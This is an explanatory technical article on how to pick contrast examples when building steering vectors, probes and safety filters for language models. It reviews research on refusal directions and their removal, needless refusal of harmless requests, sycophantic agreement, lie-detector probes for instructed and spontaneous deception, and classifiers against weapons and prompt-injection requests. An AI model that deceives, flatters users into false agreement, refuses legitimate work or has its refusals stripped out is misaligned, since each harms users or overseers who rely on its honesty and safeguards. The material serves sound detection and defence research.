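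Some of this unreliability is visible before anyone steers the model. Braun's thesis, which extends the same experiments, recommends checking how well the differences from individual pairs agree, as described earlier, and also how well the two sets separate. To measure separation, project every activation onto the steering vector and calculate

$$d' = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sigma}$$

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average projections of the two sets and σ is the typical spread within a set. When the sets overlapped, steering was weaker and moved more questions the wrong way.

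A low value is a good reason to rewrite the pairs, but a high value is weaker evidence that they capture the behavior. If the target answer were always A, the pairs would agree very well and the sets would separate cleanly because of the letter rather than the behavior.

### Refusal against ordinary requests

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built directions for 11 kinds of request that models turn down. These included requests for help with crime, requests that assume the model has a body, questions too incomplete to answer, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each direction came from 32 requests of that kind and 32 that the model should answer. Ten of the 11 directions used the same general pool of harmless requests, so only the target requests differed among those ten.

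The directions differed a lot. In Gemma 2 9B, the direction for hate speech had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the one for crime, but only 0.42 with the one for incomplete questions. Still, adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. On a test set where the unsteered model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones, every direction raised both shares to at least 92%. The way the model refused depended on the direction. With the direction for incomplete questions, its refusals expressed confusion, and with the one for requests that assume a body, they stressed that it wasn't human.

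This is roughly what we would expect from the subtraction. The model refuses the requests in every target set and answers most of those in the pool, so each difference includes refusal. Nothing in the sets separates refusing a harmful request from refusing a harmless one. At moderate strengths, steering raised refusals of harmful requests more than refusals of harmless ones, but the gap closed as the strength increased.

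Removing a direction shows how much of refusal it covers. In Gemma, no direction from a single category changed the outcome for more than 15% of the refused harmful requests, while the best mixture of categories changed it for 81%. Results also varied with the random choice of target prompts, from 17% to 64% across five draws under one mixing recipe in Qwen 7B. In a separate experiment in the paper, removing one safety direction from Gemma nearly eliminated refusals about crime and hate speech, which is hard to reconcile with the single-category figures. Still, a target set of about 30 prompts seems too small and too narrow to rely on.

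Joad and colleagues also tested whether the directions reflect the subject of the refused prompts or the reason for refusing. They rewrote 32 prompts to keep the subject but change the reason, and built a new direction by contrasting the rewritten prompts with the same harmless pool. They steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful requests. When the direction came from dangerous requests rewritten as requests for things a language model can't do, refusals that cited inability rose from 6 to 26. For example, the unsteered model called human taxidermy illegal, while the steered model replied that an AI has no personal experience and can't perform such actions.

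Three rewritings in the opposite direction raised safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two others had no measurable effect. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. The change from 6 to 26 supports this, but the three smaller changes could be due to chance. The comparison is also with the unsteered model, not the model steered along the original direction.

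A bigger gap is that the harmless pool never changed. If it consists mostly of everyday topics, every direction built against it may contain a component for sensitive topics, and rewriting the refused prompts wouldn't reveal that. A topic-matched pool should cancel this component. However, *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) reports that matched sets failed in one small model where a general pool worked. Petrov attributes this to differences too small to have an effect, but doesn't report whether scaling them up would help.

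### When the model refuses harmless requests

Needless refusal is a narrower target. A model may decline to explain how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program, because of the word "kill". The developer wants to remove that reaction without affecting proper refusals. An obvious approach is to contrast harmless requests that look harmful with harmless requests that don't. Neither set contains harmful requests, so the difference between them should not reflect actual harm.

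Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, with 128 requests of each kind. The table shows how many requests the model answered after they removed each direction.

| Direction removed | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| Harmful minus ordinary | 93.0% | 100% |
| Look-alikes minus ordinary | 46.1% | 100% |
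| Look-alikes minus ordinary, after taking out the overlap with harmful minus ordinary | 3.1% | 65.6% |

This contrast didn't isolate needless refusal, since removing the look-alike direction also made the model answer almost half of the harmful requests. The contrast may have canceled out harm, but it didn't cancel out refusal, because the model tended to refuse the look-alikes and would normally answer the ordinary requests. Joad and colleagues' results agree with this. Their direction from needlessly refused requests had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with their main safety direction, and adding it made Gemma refuse nearly everything.

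The repair in the last row of the table takes out the overlap between the two directions. If r̂ is the harmful-minus-ordinary direction, scaled to length one, and w is the look-alike direction, Wang and colleagues use

$$w' = w - \lambda\,(w \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

At λ = 1, w′ is perpendicular to r̂, so removing w′ doesn't change an activation's component along r̂.

Suppose, for example, that three numbers represent refusal, harm and alarming wording. Refused harmful requests average (2, 2, 1), refused look-alikes average (2, 0, 2), and ordinary requests average zero on all three. Removing the look-alike direction lowers the refusal component from 2 to 0.5 for a harmful request and from 2 to 0 for a look-alike. After the repair, the harmful request's refusal component stays at 2, but the look-alike's falls only to 1.33. Some needless refusals would therefore survive, as they did in the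 experiment.

The developer can lower λ to get more answers to borderline requests, such as how to cut off a fish's head, but the model may then refuse fewer harmful requests. Even at full strength, the results varied by model. Llama 3 8B went from answering 27.3% of look-alikes to 47.6%, but its answers to harmful requests also rose, from 3.1% to 6.1%. Llama 2 70B went from answering 4.7% of look-alikes to 30.5% without answering more harmful requests. The gain also varied by test. On two collections that hadn't supplied any training examples, Llama 2 7B's answer rate rose from 13.6% to 42.4% on one and from 59% to 65% on the other.

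Refusal can also end up in a vector for harmful content. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, subtracted safe conversations from unsafe ones and found that the resulting "unsafe" vector contained components for calling a request illegal or withholding details. In three of four tests, adding the vector didn't make the model's answers more harmful, apparently because its components counteracted each other. A developer who used this vector to detect harm, or subtracted it to make a model safer, would partly be detecting or subtracting refusal.

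### Agreeing with someone who is wrong

Sycophancy presents a similar difficulty because agreeing with the user is often right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *sycophantic agreement*, in which the model repeats a false claim although it can answer correctly, from *genuine agreement* with a true claim. For example, a model that can subtract 12 from 18 correctly shows sycophantic agreement if it agrees with a user who says the answer is 5.

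A developer could contrast sycophantic agreement with corrections of a false claim or with genuine agreement. These replies differ in whether they agree with the claim, whether the claim is false, and whether they give in to the user. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, sycophantic agreement is (1, 1, 1), a correction is (0, 1, 0), and genuine agreement is (1, 0, 0).

| Contrast class | Steering vector | Sycophantic agreement after subtraction | Genuine agreement after subtraction |
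|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Genuine agreement | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, −1) |

If the contrast class is corrections, subtracting the vector turns sycophantic agreement into a correction, as intended, but it also removes agreement from replies to users who are right. If the contrast class is genuine agreement, subtracting the vector preserves agreement. But the vector also represents the claim being false, so subtracting it might leave the model agreeing with a false claim as if it were true. Mixing the two classes reduces one problem only by adding some of the other.

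These features may not be separate in a real model, and how separate they are depends on the layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues built a direction for each behavior by subtracting examples without it from examples with it. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25, then became somewhat more similar again from layer 30. So in the early layers, even well-chosen examples would give little more than a general agreement vector.

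Steering began to work selectively around layer 20. Adding the sycophantic direction made the model accept more false claims but hardly changed its agreement with true ones. Subtracting the genuine direction made the model agree with fewer true claims and had little effect on its agreement with false ones. The researchers increased sycophancy in this test, rather than reducing it, because the unsteered model almost never accepted a false claim.

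The starting rate is that low because they kept only the arithmetic problems and simple factual questions that the model answered correctly when the user made no claim. Without this filter, some of the "sycophantic" examples would be ordinary mistakes, and the vector would represent ignorance as well as giving in to the user.

Flattery needs its own contrast class. The direction for praising the user had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with the directions for both kinds of agreement, so a vector that reduces false agreement may leave flattery unchanged. Vennemeyer and colleagues varied the wording of the praise and added neutral controls phrased as praise, such as "perfectly adequate". This makes the vector less likely to pick up emphatic adverbs.

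A direction that detects sycophancy may not steer it well. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes detected sycophancy in several parts of a model, but steering with a probe's direction had only limited success.

### Letting a program find the matches

Writing a close partner for every example takes a lot of work. In 2026, two groups proposed searching an existing pool of harmless examples for partners instead.

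Hiramatsu and colleagues match activations rather than texts. For each token in the target set, their program finds the contrast token whose activation has the highest cosine with it, and subtracts the two. Several target tokens can share a partner. If contrast activation aⱼ serves as a partner kⱼ times for N target tokens, the average of the differences is

$$\bar a_{\text{target}} - \sum_j \frac{k_j}{N}\, a_j$$

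If each contrast token were used exactly once, the result would be the ordinary difference of means. Reusing tokens gives extra weight to the harmless examples that resemble the target and drops those that never match. This selects similar examples from a general pool, if the pool contains any.

They train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences to split them into 16 directions, use language models to select the directions with a clear meaning, and steer with those instead of this average. To measure consistency, they steer a model on 128 instructions, ask a language model which new concept appears in each reply, and calculate how similar the concepts are. The selected directions scored higher on average than the difference of means in seven of eight settings. For unsafe conversations in Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.16 to 0.29 at another.

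None of their comparisons varies the matching, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from matching. Part of it comes from the selection step. When they replaced the autoencoder's directions with 16 random differences and selected among those, the ones that passed still beat the difference of means in five of the seven settings where any passed.

The difference of means scored higher in only one setting, and that result shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a good vector. The vector for unsafe conversations in Qwen 2.5 7B was very consistent at that layer because it represented almost only cyberattacks, so it is a poor vector for unsafe content in general.

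*Topological Steering* (Guérand and Nguyen, 2026) matches groups of examples. The method finds clusters among the activations of harmful requests. For each cluster, it takes the harmless activations nearest the center, called the *local contrast set*, and subtracts their average from the cluster's average. The final vector is a weighted sum of these differences. A cluster gets more weight if it is stable across distance scales, has no counterpart among the harmless requests and is well separated from its neighbors.

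A vector's score on new requests was the gap between the two average projections divided by the standard deviation of all the projections together. Scores were 0.001 to 0.018 higher than with the difference of means in five models. In Gemma 2 9B the score rose by 0.750, from 0.499 to 1.249, probably because the difference of means did so badly there.

The small gains are partly due to the score, which can't exceed 2 for two sets of equal size. The other five models already scored about 1.95 or more with the difference of means. The comparison also favors the new method, because Guérand and Nguyen report the layer with the largest gain for each model.

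Their tests of the model's replies compare steering with no steering, so they don't show whether a local contrast set works better than a general pool. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks, where even the nearest neighbor of a request about explosives may be quite far from it. Neither paper gives developers much reason to prefer automatic matching to writing harmless look-alikes by hand.

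Automatic matching also risks pairing a harmful request with another harmful request that was mislabeled "harmless", because the search favors similarity in every feature, including the forbidden one. Subtracting such a match removes part of the signal. A good first step is to read the contrast examples that the program chose most often.

### Building the pairs step by step

Suppose a shop's chat assistant keeps promising refunds that it has no authority to give.

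1. Write down the behavior to remove and the closest behavior to keep. Here the assistant should stop making unauthorized promises but still confirm refunds that the shop has approved. Collect examples of both, because a contrast with flat refusals alone could teach the developer's vector to oppose refunds in general.

2. Use the closest match that the behavior allows. The same customer message with two different replies is better than two different messages. Opposite instructions suit traits such as tone. Separate pools make sense when the request itself has to differ, as with refusal.

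3. Keep the template, the length of the replies and the recording position the same on both sides. If something has to vary, such as the answer letter or the product, give it the same distribution in both sets.

4. Run the unsteered model and sort the examples by what it does. The assistant must have the refund policy in front of it, or some of its false promises will be honest mistakes. For refusal, record which requests the model actually refused, on the harmless side too.

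5. Aim for about 200 varied pairs. Build a vector from each half and compare them. If the cosine is low, write more pairs before comparing contrast classes, since the differences between classes may be noise.

6. Check how well the individual differences agree and how well the sets separate. Read the pairs that point the wrong way. Some will have the wrong label, and others may show a second behavior that needs its own vector, as flattery does.

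7. Build a direction for the behavior to keep, in this case confirming approved refunds. If the steering vector overlaps with it, take out some or all of the shared part and see how much of the intended effect remains.

8. Build a second vector with a somewhat looser contrast class and tune the strength of both. If the closely matched vector does nothing, try a higher strength before giving up on it. Compare the two on free-form conversations at similar rates of success, and count the conversations that each one makes worse.

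## Choosing harmless examples for probes and filters

A detector is trained only to separate its two training sets, so it can use any feature that differs between them. Suppose every forbidden request in the training data is a question and every harmless one is a command. A rule that detects harm gets every example right, but so does a rule that detects questions. Testing on held-out data won't show which rule the detector learned, because the same coincidence appears in those examples.

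To tell the two rules apart, the developer has to add the two missing combinations, harmless questions and harmful commands. Adding only harmless questions isn't enough, because a rule that flags only harmful questions would still score perfectly and would miss every harmful command.

This applies to probes and also to filters, which are separate classifiers that block requests or replies. Many filters are fine-tuned language models.

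### Harmful requests against ordinary ones

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in probes for harmful requests. They paired public collections of harmful requests with collections of harmless ones, such as the everyday instructions in Alpaca. For each pairing, they trained a probe on the activation at the last token of each request. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of held-out requests from the same two collections.

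Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well, scoring between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The probes may also rely on wording, and the test is too easy to rule that out.

Wang and colleagues trained probes for seven models with Alpaca as the contrast class and one of two sets of harmful questions as the target. The probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of unfamiliar harmless requests, but only 0% to 43% of harmful requests from two other collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. A likely reason they missed so many harmful requests is that the training targets were mostly questions, while AdvBench and HarmBench, like Alpaca, consist mostly of commands.

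In a more direct test, GPT-4o made harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "make a bomb" became "make a bread". A good detector should let these through. A probe for Gemma 3 4B, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, correctly passed only 24.4% of them. Across three models, four harmful collections and two contrast classes, the figure was between 8% and 37%. (The caption to these results in the paper is wrong. It describes accuracy on the rewritten requests as high, when it had fallen by 63 to 91 percentage points.)

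GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions without changing their content, and the same Gemma probe passed 82.7% of them. In five other combinations of model and collection, probes passed between 90.5% and 100%. Phrasing clearly matters a lot, but some of the first rewrites were also strange, and rephrasing may have helped partly by making them more natural. For example, the instructions to GPT-4o suggested replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes".

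Alarming words also led probes to flag harmless text. *XSTest* (2023) includes safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, like the earlier example about killing a Python process. It attributes chatbots' excessive refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of these safe questions.

Reading a different layer or using a small neural network as the classifier didn't solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a request was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. They take this as evidence that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. But this test used AdvBench, HarmBench and ordinary requests, and didn't include the rewrites that the probes had misclassified.

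Asking the model to classify the request can still improve a probe. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short classification instruction after the message and read the probe at the end of that instruction. On collections left out of training, this raised AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, by up to about 4 percentage points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", and David and Fomin don't claim that the resulting probe reads harmfulness.

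### The same topic on both sides

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether probes can separate harmful requests from legitimate work on the same subject, such as deploying malware versus analyzing it during an authorized investigation. For each of five models, Schwarz computed a difference of means from 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca requests, then set the cut-off low enough to catch about 95% of harmful AdvBench requests.

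On 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with matching topics and similar framing, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, they flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

The probes had learned something about harm, because the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But topic also affected the scores. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 9 and its harmless partner scores 8, while a harmful request about fraud scores 6 and its harmless partner scores 5. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any cut-off low enough to flag the harmful fraud request also flags the harmless malware request.

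These probes rarely flagged the safe questions in XSTest, unlike Wang and colleagues' probes. The two studies used different activations, classifiers and cut-offs, so it's hard to say why their results differed. A detector that allows harmless uses of "kill" can still block people who work on dangerous subjects.

Schwarz also trained more flexible classifiers on the same AdvBench and Alpaca requests. These flagged fewer harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Training on the matched pairs worked better and recovered the distinction in all three models tested. So the activations contained the necessary information, but classifiers trained with the ordinary contrast class hadn't learned to use it. But even a perfect probe can't check facts outside the text, such as whether someone who claims to be authorized really is.

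### Random images or a named rival

The choice between a general and a specific contrast class predates these probes. Kim and colleagues introduced the *concept activation vector* for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To find the vector for stripes, a researcher collects photos of striped objects and random photos, then trains a linear classifier to separate the image model's activations on the two sets at one layer. The vector is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points toward the striped side.

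The vector can show whether stripes affect the network's answers. For each zebra photo, the researcher calculates

$$\nabla h(a)\cdot v$$

where v is the vector, a is the photo's activation, and ∇h is the gradient of the network's score for "zebra". A positive result means that a small step toward stripes raises the zebra score. The researcher then reports the share of zebra photos with a positive result.

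When the contrast class is random photos, v picks up confounds, such as fabric if most of the striped objects are shirts. Kim and colleagues also let the researcher choose a competing concept as the contrast, such as dots, and this removes the fabric confound if the dotted objects are shirts too. The vector then measures only whether an image is more striped than dotted, so its score for a plain wall may mean very little.

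A random set can also differ from the striped photos by chance. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) therefore trains 30 vectors by default, using the same striped photos each time but a different random set. It compares their results with those of vectors that separate one random set from another. This guards against an unlucky choice of random photos, but if the striped photos are all shirts, all 30 vectors will also encode fabric, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that they represent only stripes.

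### What a lie detector compares

Honest replies are the obvious contrast class for a lie detector, but they usually differ from dishonest replies in other ways too. One common design avoids some of these differences by inserting the same factual statement as the model's reply in both classes. The system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one class and a deceptive person in the other. The developer excludes the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

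An even simpler design is to ask the model "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtract the activation for "yes" from the activation for "no".

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared eight existing probes that differed mainly in their training examples. They used 1,486 factual questions, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. Three models answered each question once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who denies the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician.

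In this setup, a probe can succeed by detecting the character prompt, since every false answer comes after one. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which both answers came after the character prompt. They also built tests that separate truth from a likely confound. In the test for obedience, the system prompt requires an answer in square brackets, and the model's reply to "What is 7+6?" is either "(13)", which is true but disobedient, or "[11]", which is false but obedient.

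The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe scores every lie as more honest than every true answer. The last row shows a new probe from the same paper.

| Training contrast | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Same statement, honest or untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
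| Same statement, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest or deceptive characters with a motive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answer to "Did you lie?" after an honest or deceptive reply | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful or dishonest reply to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
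| True or false statements, plus forced opposites | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the existing probes did well when the prompts differed, but several fell below chance when the prompt was the same. The score of the probe trained on two replies to the same prompt hardly changed, and that probe also did well in both Gemma models, scoring 0.934 and 0.955. This supports matching the prompt, although that probe also had by far the most training data. The contrast isn't the only factor, since the two probes with nearly identical honesty instructions used different classifiers and layers and scored 0.824 and 0.438.

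Nearly all the existing probes failed the obedience test in Llama, because they ranked the obedient lie as more honest. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe was the exception, but it ranked answers backwards in the easiest test, so its high score isn't evidence of a good detector.

Von Klinski and colleagues added *forced opposites* to a set of true and false statements to break the link between honesty and obedience. In one example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to everything, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" counts as honest and "No" as a lie. Marks and Tegmark used the same remedy with negated statements, which reversed the link between truth and familiar word pairs. With the forced opposites, the score under the shared character prompt rose from 0.885 to 0.976.

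The perfect score on obedience is less impressive because the researchers designed the training data to remove that confound. Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confound tests but only 0.171 under the shared character prompt.

The right contrast also depends on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts what the default assistant would say as a lie, even if a character would sincerely believe it. A developer who wants a probe or filter to ignore fiction and harmless role-play needs to include examples of both in the contrast class.

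### One lie detector or several

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue for choosing the contrast to fit a particular kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes, varying the honest and deceptive instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens each probe reads. In Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. The result was similar in Llama 3.3 70B.

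They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive. But the probes could be detecting another difference between the instructions, such as whether a true statement disobeys them. The result does show that a developer should usually spend more time on the instructions than on collecting facts.

Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. Across ten test sets, the probe built from the standard pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate data, raised this average by only 0.032. Choosing the best specialized probe for each test set raised it by 0.108, but those probes were chosen after seeing the test scores, and picking the best of many scores will produce some improvement by luck.

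Other tests suggest that part of the gain is real. A probe chosen because it did best on half of a test set also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial examples of a known kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases, but ranked among the top three in only 8. The specialized probes also overlap a lot, so 16 kinds of deception probably don't need 16 detectors. A company worried about models hiding their abilities should contrast concealment with openness about those abilities, then test the probe on that behavior.

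Most training examples come from models that were told to deceive, but the more worrying cases are those in which a model deceives without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. In the spontaneous set, the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive, and another language model judged whether it did.

A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached 98% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on honest and deceptive replies) on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 89.3% on spontaneous deception, compared with 93.4% for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. Transfer failed when the probe also had to classify the kind of deception. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly identified 99.5% of honest replies but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39%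 of omissions.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also detects obvious cases. The contrast class may contribute too. Instructed lies and honest replies follow different instructions, so a probe can easily separate them by instruction instead of honesty, whereas both sides of the spontaneous set come from similar scenarios. The two directions had a cosine of about 0.5, so they overlap but aren't interchangeable. These results come from one model and artificial scenarios, but they favor including uninstructed deception and using honest replies to the same kind of temptation as the contrast class.

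### Writing down what is permitted

Anthropic's filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons use a written contrast class. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a "constitution" that lists forbidden and permitted categories in ordinary language. A language model writes examples for each category, and other programs translate, rephrase and disguise them. Anthropic then trains one classifier to check requests and another to check replies as the guarded model writes them.

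The permitted list for the chemical-weapons filter has three parts:

- Harmless chemistry, such as cooking, batteries and school laboratory work.
- Harmful requests that don't involve chemistry, such as phishing and counterfeiting. This filter should let them through because it has a narrower job.
- Harmless requests about other things. Some of these borrow words from the forbidden list, such as "purification of natural gas" and "release systems for a computer program".

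A simple example shows why the first two parts matter. If a filter gives each request one point for chemistry and one for harm, chemical-weapons requests score 2 and ordinary requests score 0, so a cut-off halfway between them is 1. A school chemistry question and a phishing request both score exactly 1. If the contrast class contains all three parts equally, its average score is ⅔ and the cut-off rises to 1⅓, so the filter lets both requests through. The real filters are language models with far more flexible rules, but training them requires the same information about where the boundary lies.

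Sharma and colleagues tested this by removing the examples written from the permitted list while keeping a general pool of harmless text. Including those examples improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%. The permitted list helps catch attacks because the researchers set each cut-off to meet a limit on false alarms. If harmless requests get lower scores, the cut-off can be lower too, and the filter catches more attacks. Removing any one of the three parts also reduced performance, especially for the classifier that checks replies.

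An early version of the filters refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A later version for chemical weapons increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The difference can't all be due to the permitted list, because Anthropic also changed the forbidden categories, training data and cut-offs.

Despite the low average, the filter is also a problem for chemists. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. In real users' conversations about chemistry, it blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% the model already refused.

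Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor in which a linear probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system uses a weighted combination of their scores to decide whether to block. In a month-long trial on production traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of queries.

That rate looks like a much smaller improvement on the newer paper's own version of the older design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%, than on the earlier figure of 0.38%. A classifier that used more compute and had no probe refused 0.038%. The clearest benefits were lower compute use and better resistance to attacks. The probe flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did, but a false alarm at the first stage only leads to another check. A probe with an imperfect contrast class can therefore be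 useful if it doesn't make the final decision.

### How much look-alikes help

Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data reduces false alarms, but sometimes only on similar look-alikes. *Prompt injection* is an attack in which text in a document or web page gives the model unauthorized instructions. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data of two injection detectors. This reduced false alarms on look-alikes from the same curated source, but not on those from other sources. With pools of 100 to 419 examples, neither detector brought false alarms on look-alikes from other sources down to 10% while keeping overall performance at the required level.

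More examples from one source may only teach the detector to recognize that source. It may be more effective to identify a feature the detector could use as a shortcut, then add harmless examples that have it and harmful examples that lack it. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) does this for formatting. Its training data include harmless requests in the same position and format as the attacks, as well as attacks in plain text. Without the varied attacks, the probe flags fewer plain-text injections. The forced opposites for lie detection also cover both cases, and their benefit carried over from simple facts to role-play.

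Someone has to check the labels of look-alikes, as Schwarz did by hand for 450 pairs, and some look-alikes will be so close to the forbidden examples that their labels are doubtful. Sharma and colleagues sometimes balanced automatically generated attacks with harmless questions on the same topics, such as "What is sarin gas?". They left this data out of the later chemical-weapons filter because preliminary experiments showed that the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made training noisier. A good look-alike can share its topic and wording with a forbidden request, but people should agree that it is harmless.

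Reducing false alarms can mean missing more attacks, and you can't judge whether that tradeoff is acceptable from the overall refusal rate. Suppose 100,000 requests include 99,000 ordinary ones, 900 harmless ones on a dangerous topic and 100 forbidden ones. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary requests and 70% of the harmless ones on the dangerous topic refuses 729 harmless requests. That is only 0.73% of all harmless traffic, but people with legitimate work in that field have most of their requests on the topic refused.

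### A mix to start from

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests. The harmless data for these probes include ordinary chat and coding traffic, short security questions that resemble attacks, and long security conversations that seem to be building toward an attack but never become malicious. The following steps adapt this approach to other detectors.

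1. List what usually accompanies the forbidden behavior: its topic, alarming words, phrasing, format, length, language and system prompt. For each item, look for harmless examples that have it and forbidden examples that lack it.

2. Start with about half ordinary examples, a quarter look-alikes and a quarter harmless examples on the forbidden topic. None of the studies above compares proportions, so this is only a first guess. If one group is small, give its examples more weight in training instead of copying them with minor changes.

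3. Take the ordinary examples from the traffic that the detector will see, including code, long conversations and other languages. Use several sources on both sides, so that the detector can't succeed by recognizing a collection.

4. Make look-alikes by keeping the wording or format of forbidden examples and changing what they ask for. Read the results and throw out nonsense like "lauder clothes". Add natural examples from other writers, since a language model may produce its own recognizable style.

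5. For the harmless examples on the forbidden topic, include questions about safety, law and history as well as advanced professional work. Ask an expert to label the difficult ones. If two experts disagree, settle the rule before training or leave the example out.

6. For a lie detector, put honest and dishonest replies under the same prompts. Include cases where honesty means disobeying an instruction, and cases where the model deceives without being told to.

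7. Train a word-counting classifier on the same data. If it does almost as well as the detector, the two sets probably still differ too much in wording.

8. Set the cut-off using realistic traffic, not the training mix, which contains far more difficult examples than most users would send. Put a separate limit on false alarms for each harmless group, and keep some look-alikes from an unused source for the final check.

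9. Turn repeated false alarms into new permitted categories and retrain. If the harmless examples on the forbidden topic still score as high as real attacks, send those cases to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer rather than blocking them automatically.

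## What to use when there is no natural counterpart

Anthropic could list what its chemical-weapons filter should let through because nobody objects to cooking, batteries or school chemistry, but some targets have no such list.

The concept may have no opposite. "Male" contrasts with "female", but "being about an animal" has no such counterpart. Bicycles and tax returns aren't animals, but neither is the counterpart of a dog. Story genres also lack opposites, as do habits such as backtracking in a reasoning model.

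In other cases, alternatives exist, but the ones close to the target still contain it. For example, an image model that has memorized a film poster may draw that poster for every reasonable description of it.

People may also disagree about what the acceptable version is. If the forbidden behavior is giving slanted answers to political questions, one person may want the model to set out several views, and another may want it to decline to answer.

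The choice of substitute depends on which of these problems applies. For example, an average over ordinary data can stand in for a missing opposite, but it can't settle a disagreement.

### A vector for "animal"

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) worked out what a vector for "animal" could mean. They studied the last step of a language model, which gives each possible next word a probability. The model has one vector ℓ for the text so far and one vector g for each word in its vocabulary, and a word's probability is proportional to exp(ℓ·g). Adding a vector v to ℓ therefore changes the log-odds between two words by v·(g₁ − g₂).

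For a concept with a natural contrast, such as male and female, v should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting anything that can vary independently, such as whether the text is in English or French. If v does this, 2v and ½v do too, so the definition fixes a direction but not a length. The word pairs show only that "queen" is more female than "king", not how female either word is or where zero lies.

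"Animal" has no such pairs, so the researchers added a requirement. Making the text more likely to be about an animal shouldn't change whether that animal is a dog or a cat. By the log-odds formula, "dog" and "cat" must then have the same dot product with v. The same holds for any two animal words, and a similar argument covers words that aren't animals. Only two values are left for the whole vocabulary, and we can move the origin so that the lower one is zero. This is their main theorem:

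$$v \cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal word} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The vector for "animal" is b times v, where v has length one and b is a positive number. "Cat" and "dog" both have the value b along v, and "teapot" has the value zero. Real models won't satisfy this exactly, and the researchers expected the values to scatter around b and zero.

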